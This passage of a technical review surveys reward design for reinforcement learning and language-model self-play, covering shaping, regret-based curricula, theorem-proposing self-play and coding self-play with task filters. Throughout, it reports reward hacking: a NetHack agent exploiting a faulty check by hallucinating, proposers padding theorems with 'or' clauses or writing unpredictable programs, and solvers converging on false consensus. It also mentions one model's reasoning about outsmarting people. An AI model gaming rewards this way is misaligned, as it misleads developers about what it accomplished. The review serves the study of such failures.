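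### Shaping that preserves the best policy

When the game's reward is sound, the danger is that a bonus will draw the agent away from it, as the television did in the maze. This can also happen in the invented example. With the corrected check, finding the oracle scores 12 and careful exploration scores 10. Doubling the weight on the AI-made reward puts careful exploration ahead, 20 to 19.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add a bonus without this risk. The designer gives each state $s$ of the environment a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and rewards the agent for changes in potential. For a move from $s$ to $s'$ the bonus is

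$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. When the bonuses of an episode with $N$ steps are added up, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on where the agent starts, so the ranking of behaviors stays the same. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describe an earlier robot that received a bonus for riding a bicycle toward a goal and learned to ride in small circles. With a potential-based bonus, it would have lost as much on the half of each circle that led away from the goal as it gained on the other half. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added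 bonus can change the best policy in some environment.

The original result covers potentials that depend only on the current state. Curiosity rewards and Motif's reward also depend on the past, such as how often a message has appeared. Forbes and colleagues extended the guarantee to these rewards if the environment has episodes and no bonus depends on actions the agent has yet to take. In the simplest version, the agent collects its bonuses as usual, and the algorithm subtracts them all, adjusted for discounting, at the last step. In small grid worlds, this prevented agents from settling on poor policies.

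In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a weakness in the existing methods when they tested them on a longer game, Montezuma's Revenge. None of the methods did better than ordinary random network distillation. One of them preserves the best policy by fading the bonus to zero during training, but the bonus then stops helping with exploration. The paper's own method changes the bonus only where it would otherwise alter which action is best, and it outperformed the ordinary bonus. However, the proof assumes that the true long-term value of each action is known, while a working agent has to estimate those values.

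A guarantee about the best policy is also little help in predicting how fast the agent will find it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the size of the external rewards. Adding a constant $c$ to every potential leaves the designer's preferences between states unchanged but shifts the bonus at each ordinary step by $-(1-\gamma)c$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 10$, the bonus falls by 0.1 at each of these steps, which can change what the agent tries early on.

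Shaping would not have closed the loophole in NetHack. It preserves whichever policy is best under the game's reward, and in the invented example that policy is hallucinating, which earns 15 points while the alternative earns 5. Shaping only prevents a bonus from changing which policy is best, so it depends on the game's reward being correct.

### Letting the game's reward set the weight

A different approach keeps the bonus but adjusts its weight during training. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, start from the usual mixed objective, in which the agent maximizes the game's reward plus a curiosity reward. They then require the resulting policy to earn as much of the game's reward as the best policy trained for that reward alone. Writing $J_{E+I}$ for the expected total of both rewards and $J_E$ for the game's share, the problem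 is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi').$$

No one knows the right-hand side in advance, so the algorithm trains two policies, a mixed one and one that pursues only the game's reward. At each step the mixed policy maximizes

$$(1 + \alpha)\, r_{\text{game}} + r_{\text{curiosity}}.$$

If the mixed policy falls behind on the game's reward, $\alpha$ rises and curiosity matters less. If it pulls ahead, $\alpha$ falls and the agent explores more.

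Chen and colleagues compared methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game, using random network distillation as the curiosity reward. With a fixed weight on curiosity, a run had an estimated 49 percent chance of beating one trained on the game's reward alone, so curiosity helped about as often as it hurt. The constrained method raised that chance to 65 percent, and it had a 59 percent chance of beating a version that faded curiosity out. In some games, such as Carnival, the constrained method increased exploration late in training, which a fading schedule cannot do.

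The gain comes mainly from avoiding harm in games where curiosity distracts the agent. In games where curiosity already helped, the constrained method had an average normalized score of 436, compared with 427 for the best fixed-weight version, with confidence intervals from about 100 to more than 800. Preliminary tests with another curiosity reward showed less consistent improvements. Forbes and colleagues add that the method has no theoretical guarantee of preserving the best policy and needs extra network components and computation.

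The constraint also relies on the game's reward being correct. In NetHack, a policy trained on that reward alone earned none at first, so almost any behavior would have satisfied the constraint and the agent would have been free to explore. Once either policy discovered the hallucination trick, the constraint would have required the mixed policy to match its success.

### Several rewards for one language model

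D'Oro suspected in 2023 that chat models might develop similar problems, since developers often train them on combinations of rewards. Such combinations are now routine. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) cites Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model whose developers combined automatic correctness checks, learned reward models and a separately weighted reward for length. Recent papers report more ordinary problems than the one in NetHack. One reward crowds out another, or the update rule fails to preserve the difference between them.

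Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, traced part of the trouble to GRPO, which scores each attempt against the others in its group. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a question and can earn one point for a correct answer and one for the right format. If the better attempt leads by one point, GRPO gives it an advantage of 0.71. If it leads by two points, the advantage is still 0.71, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. Their method instead standardizes each reward separately before adding them, which gives 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, this raised accuracy by up to 6.3 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 2.3 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model, and more answers stayed within the length limit.

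Standardizing each reward separately does not resolve a direct conflict between them. Suppose two attempts are correct but too long and a third is short but wrong. Each earns one point in total, so the model learns nothing from the group under GRPO. It also learns nothing if the rewards are standardized separately and weighted equally, because the scores for correctness are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, those for length are −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, and they cancel exactly. Liu and colleagues nevertheless give this pattern as an example that their method would handle. The model learns from this group only if the designer gives one reward more weight.

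Even then, weights may not work as intended. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, a model often pursues the easy one whatever the weights are. Which reward levels off first also varies by task. In a visual classification task, *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) found that the format reward leveled off early and could drown out accuracy. *SAW* (2026) found the reverse in training on software tool use, where correctness leveled off quickly and format kept changing. A schedule that suits one task may therefore be wrong for another. *SAW* adapts the weights to the stage of training, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shifts them away from rewards the model has already mastered. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for whether rewards tend to rise together or trade off.

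A stricter option is to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one. In the version that Liu and colleagues tested, the model earns the reward for brevity only if its answer is good enough:

$$r_{\text{easy}}' = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Models trained this way did better on the more important objective than models that only gave it a larger weight. The corrected oracle task works on the same principle, because the agent gets the reward only if it is not hallucinating. But Klissarov and colleagues could write that condition only after they watched the agent play and learned how it was cheating.

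## Task proposers rewarded for difficulty: mazes and theorem proving

Like the human-written success check in NetHack, the reward used to train a task proposer can be faulty. The simplest reward for difficulty rises as the solver's score falls, so it is highest for impossible tasks. In a maze, the proposer can earn it by walling off the goal. Researchers call training with this reward minimax training, because the proposer tries to minimize the score that the solver tries to maximize.

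Absolute Zero and AMIGo withhold or deduct the proposer's reward when the solver never succeeds. This removes the incentive to set impossible tasks, but it also discourages possible tasks that are slightly too hard for the solver, because the solver fails every attempt in both cases.

### Rewarding regret instead of failure

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, used a second agent to tell these cases apart. In their method, PAIRED, the proposer chooses a starting point and a goal on a grid and then places walls one at a time. Two agents attempt the finished maze. One is the learner, which the designers want to train. The other is on the proposer's side, and both of them earn the gap between its score and the learner's:

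$$\text{regret} = U(\text{second agent}) - U(\text{learner})$$

The learner's reward is the negative of this number. Strictly, regret is the gap between the best possible score and the learner's score. Here, the second agent's score is used in place of the best possible score. The table compares the two ways of rewarding the proposer, using invented scores.

| Maze | Second agent | Learner | Reward for failure | Reward for regret |
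|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Hard but possible | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Easy | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

A proposer rewarded for the learner's failures favors impossible mazes. If it is instead rewarded for regret, the second agent's score minus the learner's, an impossible maze earns nothing because both agents fail. The reward is highest for mazes that the second agent can solve but the learner can't yet. Mazes that are possible but too hard for both agents also earn nothing, so the second agent's ability limits how difficult the proposer's mazes can usefully be.

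If quick solutions score more than slow ones, regret also favors simple tasks. Suppose the learner fails two mazes, and the second agent scores 0.9 on the short one and 0.6 on the long one. The proposer then earns more for the short maze, much as Alice earned more for the simplest task that Bob could not do.

Dennis and colleagues proved that the learner's worst-case regret is as small as possible if training reaches an equilibrium, meaning that neither the learner nor the other two acting together could do better by changing strategy. At equilibrium, the learner also succeeds in every solvable maze, provided that a single policy can do so and that success and failure are far enough apart in score. Training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

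PAIRED prepared its learner for unfamiliar mazes better than minimax training or random layouts did. On two difficult mazes designed by people, its learner succeeded in 40 and 18 percent of trials, compared with 10 and 0 percent after minimax training. A learner trained on random layouts never succeeded on either. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs.

The team also tested a simulated one-legged robot whose proposer could push on its joints. They capped the strength of the pushes and raised the cap over 300 rounds. At full strength, the minimax proposer drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's proposer could get reward only by keeping the task feasible.

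### Estimating regret without a second agent

PAIRED's proposer is hard to train because it makes a long series of choices before it learns whether the maze produced any regret. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the trained proposer with random edits. The method, ACCEL, starts from empty rooms, adds or removes a few blocks, and keeps the edited maze if its estimated regret is high. The learner trains only on mazes that pass this test. ACCEL assumes that a small edit to a useful maze will often produce another useful one.

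ACCEL's learners had a nearly perfect solve rate on a set of test mazes, while the next best method's rate was below 80 percent. That method also kept mazes with high estimated regret but generated them at random, so ACCEL's edits to existing mazes account for much of the gain.

ACCEL has no second agent and estimates regret from the learner's own predictions. As the learner moves through a maze, it predicts how much reward is still to come, and the estimate measures how far the results exceed those predictions. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested whether such estimates pick out useful tasks. They collected 2,500 layouts, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, for a simulated robot that navigates by laser range readings. The estimate from the ACCEL paper was only weakly related to how much the robot could still learn from a layout, and it was high for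 many layouts the robot had already mastered. Another common estimate, which uses the best score so far on a layout, was unrelated to how much was left to learn. The researchers suspect that the robot predicts reward poorly because it sees so little of its surroundings.

They proposed a simpler measure, called learnability. If the agent solves a layout with probability $p$, its learnability is

$$p(1-p).$$

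The first factor reflects how often the agent gets a success to learn from, and the second how much room it has to improve. Their product is 0.25 at a success rate of 50 percent, 0.09 at 90 percent, and zero for mastered or impossible layouts. By default, the method regularly tests the current agent on 5,000 random layouts and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of the training layouts come from this set, and the other half are new random layouts. The method outperformed the regret-based ones in all four environments. With a single robot, the methods had similar average success rates, and the advantage came from the layouts on which each agent did worst.

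Regret worked about as well as learnability when the researchers could approximate it closely. They did this by ranking layouts by the robot's failure rate and allowing only layouts known to be solvable. Without the restriction, the same ranking performed poorly because it favored unsolvable layouts, which is the original problem with minimax.

Learnability is subject to a version of the noisy-TV problem, because a task decided by a coin toss always has a success rate of one half and therefore the highest possible learnability. Rutherford and colleagues considered only deterministic tasks in which the agent either succeeds or fails.

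### Regret that training cannot reduce

Exact regret can also mislead a proposer. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a corridor that ends in a T, with the goal on the left or the right. The agent cannot see which side the goal is on, so it can only guess. It earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one, which averages to 0. An agent that knew the answer would earn 1, so the regret is 1, and practice cannot reduce it.

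In the same example, the proposer can also choose ordinary mazes, where regret is never above 0.9. A proposer that maximizes regret will eventually set only the T-shaped corridors. The agent then stops practicing the mazes, although it could still learn to solve them.

The team showed this with a game of 64 levers, only one of which is correct. In some rounds the agent sees which lever to pull, and in others it has to guess. The guessing rounds had ten times the reward, so they also had the most regret. An agent trained on high-regret rounds guessed correctly about once in 64 tries, which is the best possible rate. But it also failed when the answer was visible, because it had almost never trained on such rounds.

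The proposed remedy trains in stages. Once regret on the worst tasks stops falling, the method freezes the agent's behavior on those tasks, removes every task the agent cannot distinguish from them, and repeats the process on the rest. With this method, the agent in the lever game always pulled the correct lever when it could see the answer. The method requires knowing which tasks would look identical to the agent, which is often impractical outside small test environments.

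Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to have irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that it had rarely caused trouble in earlier benchmarks. They suggest that inaccurate regret estimates may even have helped, because a proposer that measures regret badly does not settle on the tasks with the highest regret. Better estimates could therefore make this problem worse.

### A quality score for invented theorems

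In theorem proving, the proposer writes a mathematical statement and the solver tries to prove it. Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, checks the proof, so the solver's reward depends on whether the proof is valid. If the proposer earns nothing for statements that the solver never proves, it can't earn reward for false statements. It can still earn reward for a true statement that is hard to prove but useless.

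Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran such a system for much longer than earlier work had. They wanted to solve as many as possible of 3,323 Lean problems, which software had translated from ordinary mathematics ranging from grade school to university level. They had already removed easy problems and those that seemed impossible to prove. The solver and proposer both started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs.

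In each round of Self-Guided Self-Play, the solver makes eight attempts at every problem. For each problem it has not yet solved, the proposer reads the problem and writes a simpler theorem that might help. The solver makes eight attempts at the new theorem as well. It then trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts. The proposer's reward for a new theorem is a product:

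$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

The first term is $1 - s$, where $s$ is the solve rate, except that it is zero if every attempt failed or if $s$ is among the highest 30 percent in the batch.

The second term comes from a third copy of the model, called the Guide. Before the run, the team fine-tuned it on 2,048 sample answers from GPT-4.1 mini, because nearly half of its answers had the wrong format. After that it stayed frozen. The Guide rates the theorem's relevance to the unsolved problem from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also gives a redundancy mark of 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 if it does not. The score is

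$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\; \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big),$$

and a complexity of 3 or 4 sets it to zero. The highest possible score is 8.

Suppose the proposer writes two theorems, one clean and one cluttered, and neither is among the easiest 30 percent.

| Theorem | Solved | $R_{\text{solve}}$ | Relevance, complexity, redundancy | $R_{\text{guide}}$ | Product |
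|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 4, 0, 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Cluttered | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 2.625 |

The cluttered theorem has the higher reward on difficulty alone, but the clean one has the higher reward once difficulty is multiplied by the quality score. If the Guide had rated the cluttered conclusion one point more complex, that theorem's reward would have been zero. The NetHack agent's rewards were added together, so a large enough value of one could make up for a lack of the other. Multiplying two scores prevents this when either is zero.

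However, the rubric penalizes clutter more than irrelevance. A tidy theorem unrelated to the unsolved problem gets a relevance of 1 and a total score of 4. If the solver proves it once in eight attempts, the product is 3.5, the same as for the clean and relevant theorem above.

### How much the quality score helped

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did with four attempts per problem. This comparison favors the small model, which had by then made about 1,600 attempts per problem and trained on its successes. The result shows what long training on a fixed set of problems can achieve, but the small model may still be the weaker prover on new ones.

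A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 3,323 problems, without any invented theorems. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of problems solved, $R_C$, after the models had generated $C$ outputs:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the share solved at the start, $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$ set the position and steepness of the curve, and $A$ is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited computation. The ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play was 7 percent higher than for reinforcement learning alone. When the team refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1 percent, so the 7 percent gap is well outside the error of the fit.

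The full method also solved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 problems that reinforcement learning alone never solved. This figure is less informative because the team selected only problems the other run had failed to solve and gave the full method about twice as many outputs. A second run of ordinary reinforcement learning would probably have solved some of these problems too.

The team then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the Guide's score, the proposer still received an unsolved problem each time, but its reward depended only on the solve rate. After about 4 million outputs, it began to write theorems whose long conclusions were made up of statements joined by "or". These theorems eventually made up more than 80 percent of its output, compared with less than 10 percent of the original problems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original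 length. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the original problems.

A statement of the form "A or B or C" is true if any of its parts is true. Adding parts to a theorem therefore can't make it false, but it can make it harder to prove, presumably because the solver has to find the part that works. The theorems were provable and suitably difficult, so a task filter based on solve rate would have admitted them. The proposer without the Guide supplied more usable training theorems than the full system did, but its theorems helped less with the target problems.

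The fitted ceiling was modestly higher with the Guide (67.1 percent) than without it (65.5 percent), a gap not much larger than the uncertainty of the fit. But the full system was ahead throughout training, and the collapse began late, so a longer run might have widened the gap.

Showing the proposer an unsolved problem appears to have mattered more than the Guide. When the team removed both, the proposer wrote many difficult theorems, but the system did no better than reinforcement learning alone. A fixed proposer, which saw the unsolved problems but was never trained, did better than that but worse than the trained proposer without the Guide. The solver soon mastered what the fixed proposer could write and ran short of new material.

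Bailey and colleagues also found that as the solver came closer to solving a target, it trained on more of the theorems invented for that target. They take this as a sign that the theorems were useful stepping stones. The same pattern would appear if the solver were simply improving in that area of mathematics, because it would then be better able to solve both the target and the easier theorems related to it.

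The solver's update rule can also deprive the proposer of reward. In one test, the team trained the solver with CISPO, which is related to GRPO. The solver's attempts soon became nearly identical, so it solved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer received no reward in either case, and the final result was essentially the same as using CISPO without invented theorems. The default update rule kept the attempts varied enough for the proposer to learn.

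### People behind the self-guidance

People contributed more to Self-Guided Self-Play than its name suggests. To write the Guide's instructions, the team ran a long test, read the resulting theorems, and revised the prompt to penalize the flaws they found. The final prompt explicitly penalizes conclusions that join several unrelated statements with "or". This is human supervision, although it takes far less effort than reading every theorem.

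The Guide kept "or" statements rare after people had told it to look for them, which is good evidence that a frozen model can apply a rule consistently for millions of outputs. The experiment did not test whether the Guide would recognize a kind of useless theorem that nobody had anticipated. The Guide's scores stayed high throughout training, but a proposer that had learned to exploit the Guide would produce high scores too. The counts of "or" statements and the lengths of conclusions are better evidence because they do not depend on the Guide's scores.

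Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen Guide to be insufficient for the hardest problems because the most useful stepping stones change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide on which theorems led to solutions. It would then be a judge that learns within the training loop, which carries its own risks.

### Proposers that keep writing the same question

The "or" statements are an extreme case of a common pattern, in which a proposer finds a type of task that earns reward and keeps producing it. Several papers from 2026 studied this pattern in R-Zero, whose proposer writes mathematics questions and earns the most reward when about half of the solver's answers agree. R-Zero already discourages repetition by grouping the questions in each batch by how much their wording overlaps and deducting more reward from questions in larger groups.

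*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty fell during training while the questions became more repetitive. The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can return to questions from earlier rounds without being penalized. It also compares only wording, and a puzzle about chickens and rabbits can share few words with one about cars and wheels but lead to the same equations.

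*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) measured the loss of variety by sorting questions into 128 groups by meaning. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 of the groups. After training with R-Zero, its questions covered only 65, and one group held 951 questions. Nearly all of those asked for the smallest $n$ that makes one polynomial divisible by another, with slightly different polynomials each time.

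In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds and found that most of the narrowing happened between the first and second. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average agreement among the solver's answers rose from 0.71 to 0.92, although only questions with agreement between 0.3 and 0.7 qualify for training. The proposer was supposed to write difficult questions, but most of them had become too easy to use. Measures of repeated wording barely changed.

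Mishra's remedy is a bonus for neglected topics. If $g(p)$ is the reward for suitable difficulty, $n_c$ is a running count of questions in the same group, and $\bar n$ is the average count over all groups, the proposer earns

$$r = g(p)\left(1 + \lambda e^{-n_c/\bar n}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 5$, a question earns 6 times its basic reward if its group is unused, about 2.8 times if the group has an average count, and about 1.1 times if the group has four times the average. Because the bonus multiplies the difficulty reward, a question of unsuitable difficulty still earns nothing, however unusual its topic. The counts carry over between rounds, so returning to a heavily used group in a later round still earns only a small bonus.

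The new proposer's questions covered 107 of the 128 groups. The solver improved only slightly, and the gain was sensitive to the weight $\lambda$. On a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 79.6 to 81.0 percent, about seven more problems. With $\lambda$ set to 1 or 8, accuracy was lower than with ordinary R-Zero. Mishra also acknowledges that the same model of meaning defined the bonus and measured the improvement in coverage, so an independent measure would be more convincing.

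Li and colleagues instead compare the methods needed to solve the questions. A coding model turns each question into a short program without the story, and the system compares it with the programs for all earlier questions. The proposer loses reward if its question is too similar to any single earlier one or to the collection as a whole. The solver also reviews some old questions so that it does not forget them. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average score over seven mathematics tests was 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five. R-Zero averaged 49.1 and usually stopped improving or declined after three rounds.

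Dineen and colleagues restrict what the proposer can write instead of changing its reward. For each batch, their method blocks a random 15 or 25 percent of the model's vocabulary, except the symbols needed for formatting. This may block a template the proposer uses often, and because the blocked words change with each batch, the proposer cannot rely on a fixed set of substitutes. The method needs no formula for variety, which the proposer could exploit.

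After ordinary self-play, the 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 39.4 over six mathematics tests, only slightly above the untrained model's 38.9. Blocking 25 percent of the vocabulary raised the average to 43.8. For the 4-billion-parameter model, blocking 25 percent lowered the average from 38.3 to 36.5, while blocking 15 percent raised it to 39.3. To check whether the questions were better, the team kept only those whose answers another model confirmed and used them to train a new solver. It averaged 41.3, compared with 38.2 for a solver trained on confirmed questions from ordinary R-Zero.

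More variety did not make the proposer's answers more accurate. In the first round, 56 to 81 percent were correct, depending on the setting. By the last round, accuracy had fallen to about 32 to 39 percent in every setting, including those with blocked words. The solver's attempts can disagree because a question is hard or because it makes no sense, and none of these remedies distinguishes these cases.

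*DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward et al., 2026) avoids part of this problem by starting from problems with known answers. It applies ACCEL's approach to word problems, keeping an archive divided into categories such as scientific and environmental. A language model rewrites existing problems to fill the weaker categories, and a new problem replaces an old one only if its learnability, $p(1-p)$, is higher. Training on the evolving archive worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning or selecting existing problems by learnability.

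The categories guarantee varied settings, but this is the superficial variety that Li and colleagues warn about. One published example is a problem about how long a fog bank takes to cover a city 72 miles wide if it covers 9 miles every 256 minutes. The rewritten version moves the fog to a scientific experiment and changes miles to kilometers, but the answer is still 2,048 minutes.

Other rewrites change the mathematics, so the model also has to work out a new answer. In another version of the fog problem, the fog starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes and slows "uniformly" to half that speed by the far side of the city. The stored answer, 384 minutes, is correct if the speed falls steadily over time, but the answer is about 399 minutes if it falls steadily with distance. To stop errors from building up, the method regularly puts original problems back into the archive and uses problems less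 if they have been rewritten many times.

Most of these safeguards become less reliable outside mathematics and code. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that without a way to check answers, the solve rate is unreliable, so a proposer may swing between trivial tasks and hopelessly hard ones. It also warns that proposers tend to favor clean, familiar tasks over rarer and more demanding ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors or logical paradoxes. A quality score like the Guide's, which rewards clean and simple statements, could strengthen that tendency. In Self-Guided Self-Play, the 3,323 target problems counteracted this tendency by giving the proposer a different starting point each time.

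## Coding self-play with and without a filter on tasks

Self-play systems have trouble checking the answers to word problems. Programs are easier to check because an interpreter can supply the answer, but only if the program runs and always gives the same output. A model that writes thousands of programs will write many that fail to run or give inconsistent output, and a task filter can discard them. Pu and colleagues tested self-play without this filter.

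### How Absolute Zero makes its own coding tasks

In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues use one language model as both proposer and solver. Each task starts from a program, an input, and the output the program gives for that input. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, the input is 3 and the output is 7. The system can hide any of the three:

- The solver sees the program and the 3, and predicts the 7.
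- The solver sees the program and the 7, and looks for an input that produces it. Any such input counts.
- The solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The system also tests it on examples that the solver has not seen.

Training starts from a single program, which returns its input unchanged. When the proposer writes a new program, it sees six earlier ones and is told to write something different. Python then runs the program. To enter the training pool, the program must finish without an error, use no forbidden modules, and give the same output on two runs. The filter also affects the proposer's reward, because a proposal that fails these checks earns a penalty.

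Checking that two runs match is a weak test of consistency. A program that prints heads or tails at random passes half the time, and one that gives a different result once in 20 runs passes about 90 percent of the time. The list of forbidden modules helps because it includes those for random numbers and dates.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics tests. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 existing problems, scored 48.6. Absolute Zero's advantage came from coding. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 without any training on mathematics problems, but three models trained on such problems scored between 41.6 and 45.8. Gains among the coding models increased with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3.2 points and sometimes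 produced alarming reasoning about outsmarting people.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model that scored 46.8 with the full method. The score fell to 45.4 when they left the proposer untrained and to 43.8 when they stopped showing it earlier programs, so showing it those programs mattered more than training it.

The form of the proposer's reward also seems to matter little in this system. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, replaced the reward with one that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, and accuracy fell by 2 percent. They also found that the trained model beat the original when each had only a few attempts at a problem, but the original matched it when each had many. Training had apparently made the model more likely to find solutions it could already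 reach, without adding many new ones.

### Seven combinations of reward and filter

Pu and colleagues focused on one of the three tasks, predicting a program's output. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, in both roles for up to 700 steps and varied three settings.

The solver earned either a grounded reward or a self-consistency reward. The proposer always earned one minus the solve rate, which was computed by comparing the solver's answers with the interpreter's output in some runs and with the proposer's own predicted output in others. The filter was either on, with the same two-run check, or off, so that every proposal the system could read entered the pool.

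The team repeated the experiment in a small language made for the purpose. It has 15 operations, such as adding two numbers or taking the larger one. Its programs use two whole-number variables and return a single whole number, and the same inputs always give the same result. The model had no earlier experience of the language. Here the filter removed programs that failed on any of 25 test inputs, for example by dividing by zero.

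The table shows final accuracy. The untrained model scored about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

| Filter | Source of the proposer's reference answer | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Interpreter | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Proposer's prediction | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
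| Off | Proposer's prediction | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Interpreter | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Proposer's prediction | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run with the filter learned and every run without it collapsed. Outside the training task, unfiltered models also got worse at finding inputs and writing code, while filtered models improved at both.

In the small language, only the unfiltered runs with a self-consistency solver collapsed, falling to 0.38 and 0.18. Those falls are much too large to be chance variation in the test, but the smaller differences mean little because the test had only 150 problems. Pu and colleagues count the filtered run at 0.60 as learning and the unfiltered run at 0.58 as staying at its starting level, although those scores are only three problems apart.

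### Two routes to collapse

Under the self-consistency reward, the unfiltered solvers' attempts came to agree on wrong answers. Pu and colleagues measured this by the gap between the self-consistency reward and true accuracy. The gap is 1 when all 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, because the reward is then 1 and the accuracy is 0. In both unfiltered Python runs with this reward, the gap came close to 1 within about 200 steps.

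Rewarding a solver when its attempts agree can strengthen a shared mistake even on a well-formed question, but this happens more easily when the question has no correct answer. If a program crashes or prints something different each time it runs, the solver can't be right, yet all its attempts can give the same stock answer and earn the full reward. Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on a false consensus, bad tasks earned higher rewards than clean ones, so low rewards can't be relied on to limit the influence of bad tasks on training.

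Solvers with a grounded reward collapsed only in Python, and for a different reason. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on details the solver could not know. For example, Python may list the members of a set in a different order on each run. The interpreter's output is then one of several possible results, so a solver that fully understands the program can still receive no reward.

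The proposer's reward encouraged unpredictable programs, just as a reward for failure encourages mazes with the goal walled off. In the small language, which has no unpredictable programs, the grounded solvers stayed near their starting score.

### A proposer that knows the true answers

Both unfiltered Python runs with a self-consistency solver collapsed, but the run that used the interpreter's output in the proposer's reward collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox", since access to the truth would be expected to help. The solver doesn't get this information, because its reward depends only on whether its attempts agree. In their explanation, a proposer with access to the truth writes cleaner and better-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts agree more readily, so the solver reaches a false consensus sooner.

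This explanation is hard to reconcile with the collapse of the grounded solvers. In that case, the proposer had the same reward and also had no filter, and it filled the pool with ambiguous programs.

The reward formulas may also favor tasks on which every attempt gives the same wrong answer. On such a task, the solver earns the full reward for agreement, and a proposer scored against the interpreter earns the full reward for difficulty. A proposer scored against its own prediction would often earn little, because it is the same model as the solver and will often make the same mistake and count the wrong answer as correct.

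The evidence for the paradox is thin in either case. It rests on a comparison of two training curves, and the final result was different in the small language, where the run with the interpreter-scored proposer finished at 0.38, above the other run's 0.18. With the filter on, training with the same pair of rewards reached 0.67 in Python with no sign of collapse.

### Letting some bad tasks through

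Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested filters that let some failing programs through. Programs that passed the check always entered the pool, and those that failed entered with a fixed probability. In these runs, the solver's reward was based on self-consistency and the proposer's on its own predictions, so neither reward depended on the interpreter.

At 5 percent leakage, the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate output-prediction problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy on those separate problems was still 0.651 at 20 percent leakage, but it was 0.004 at 40 percent.

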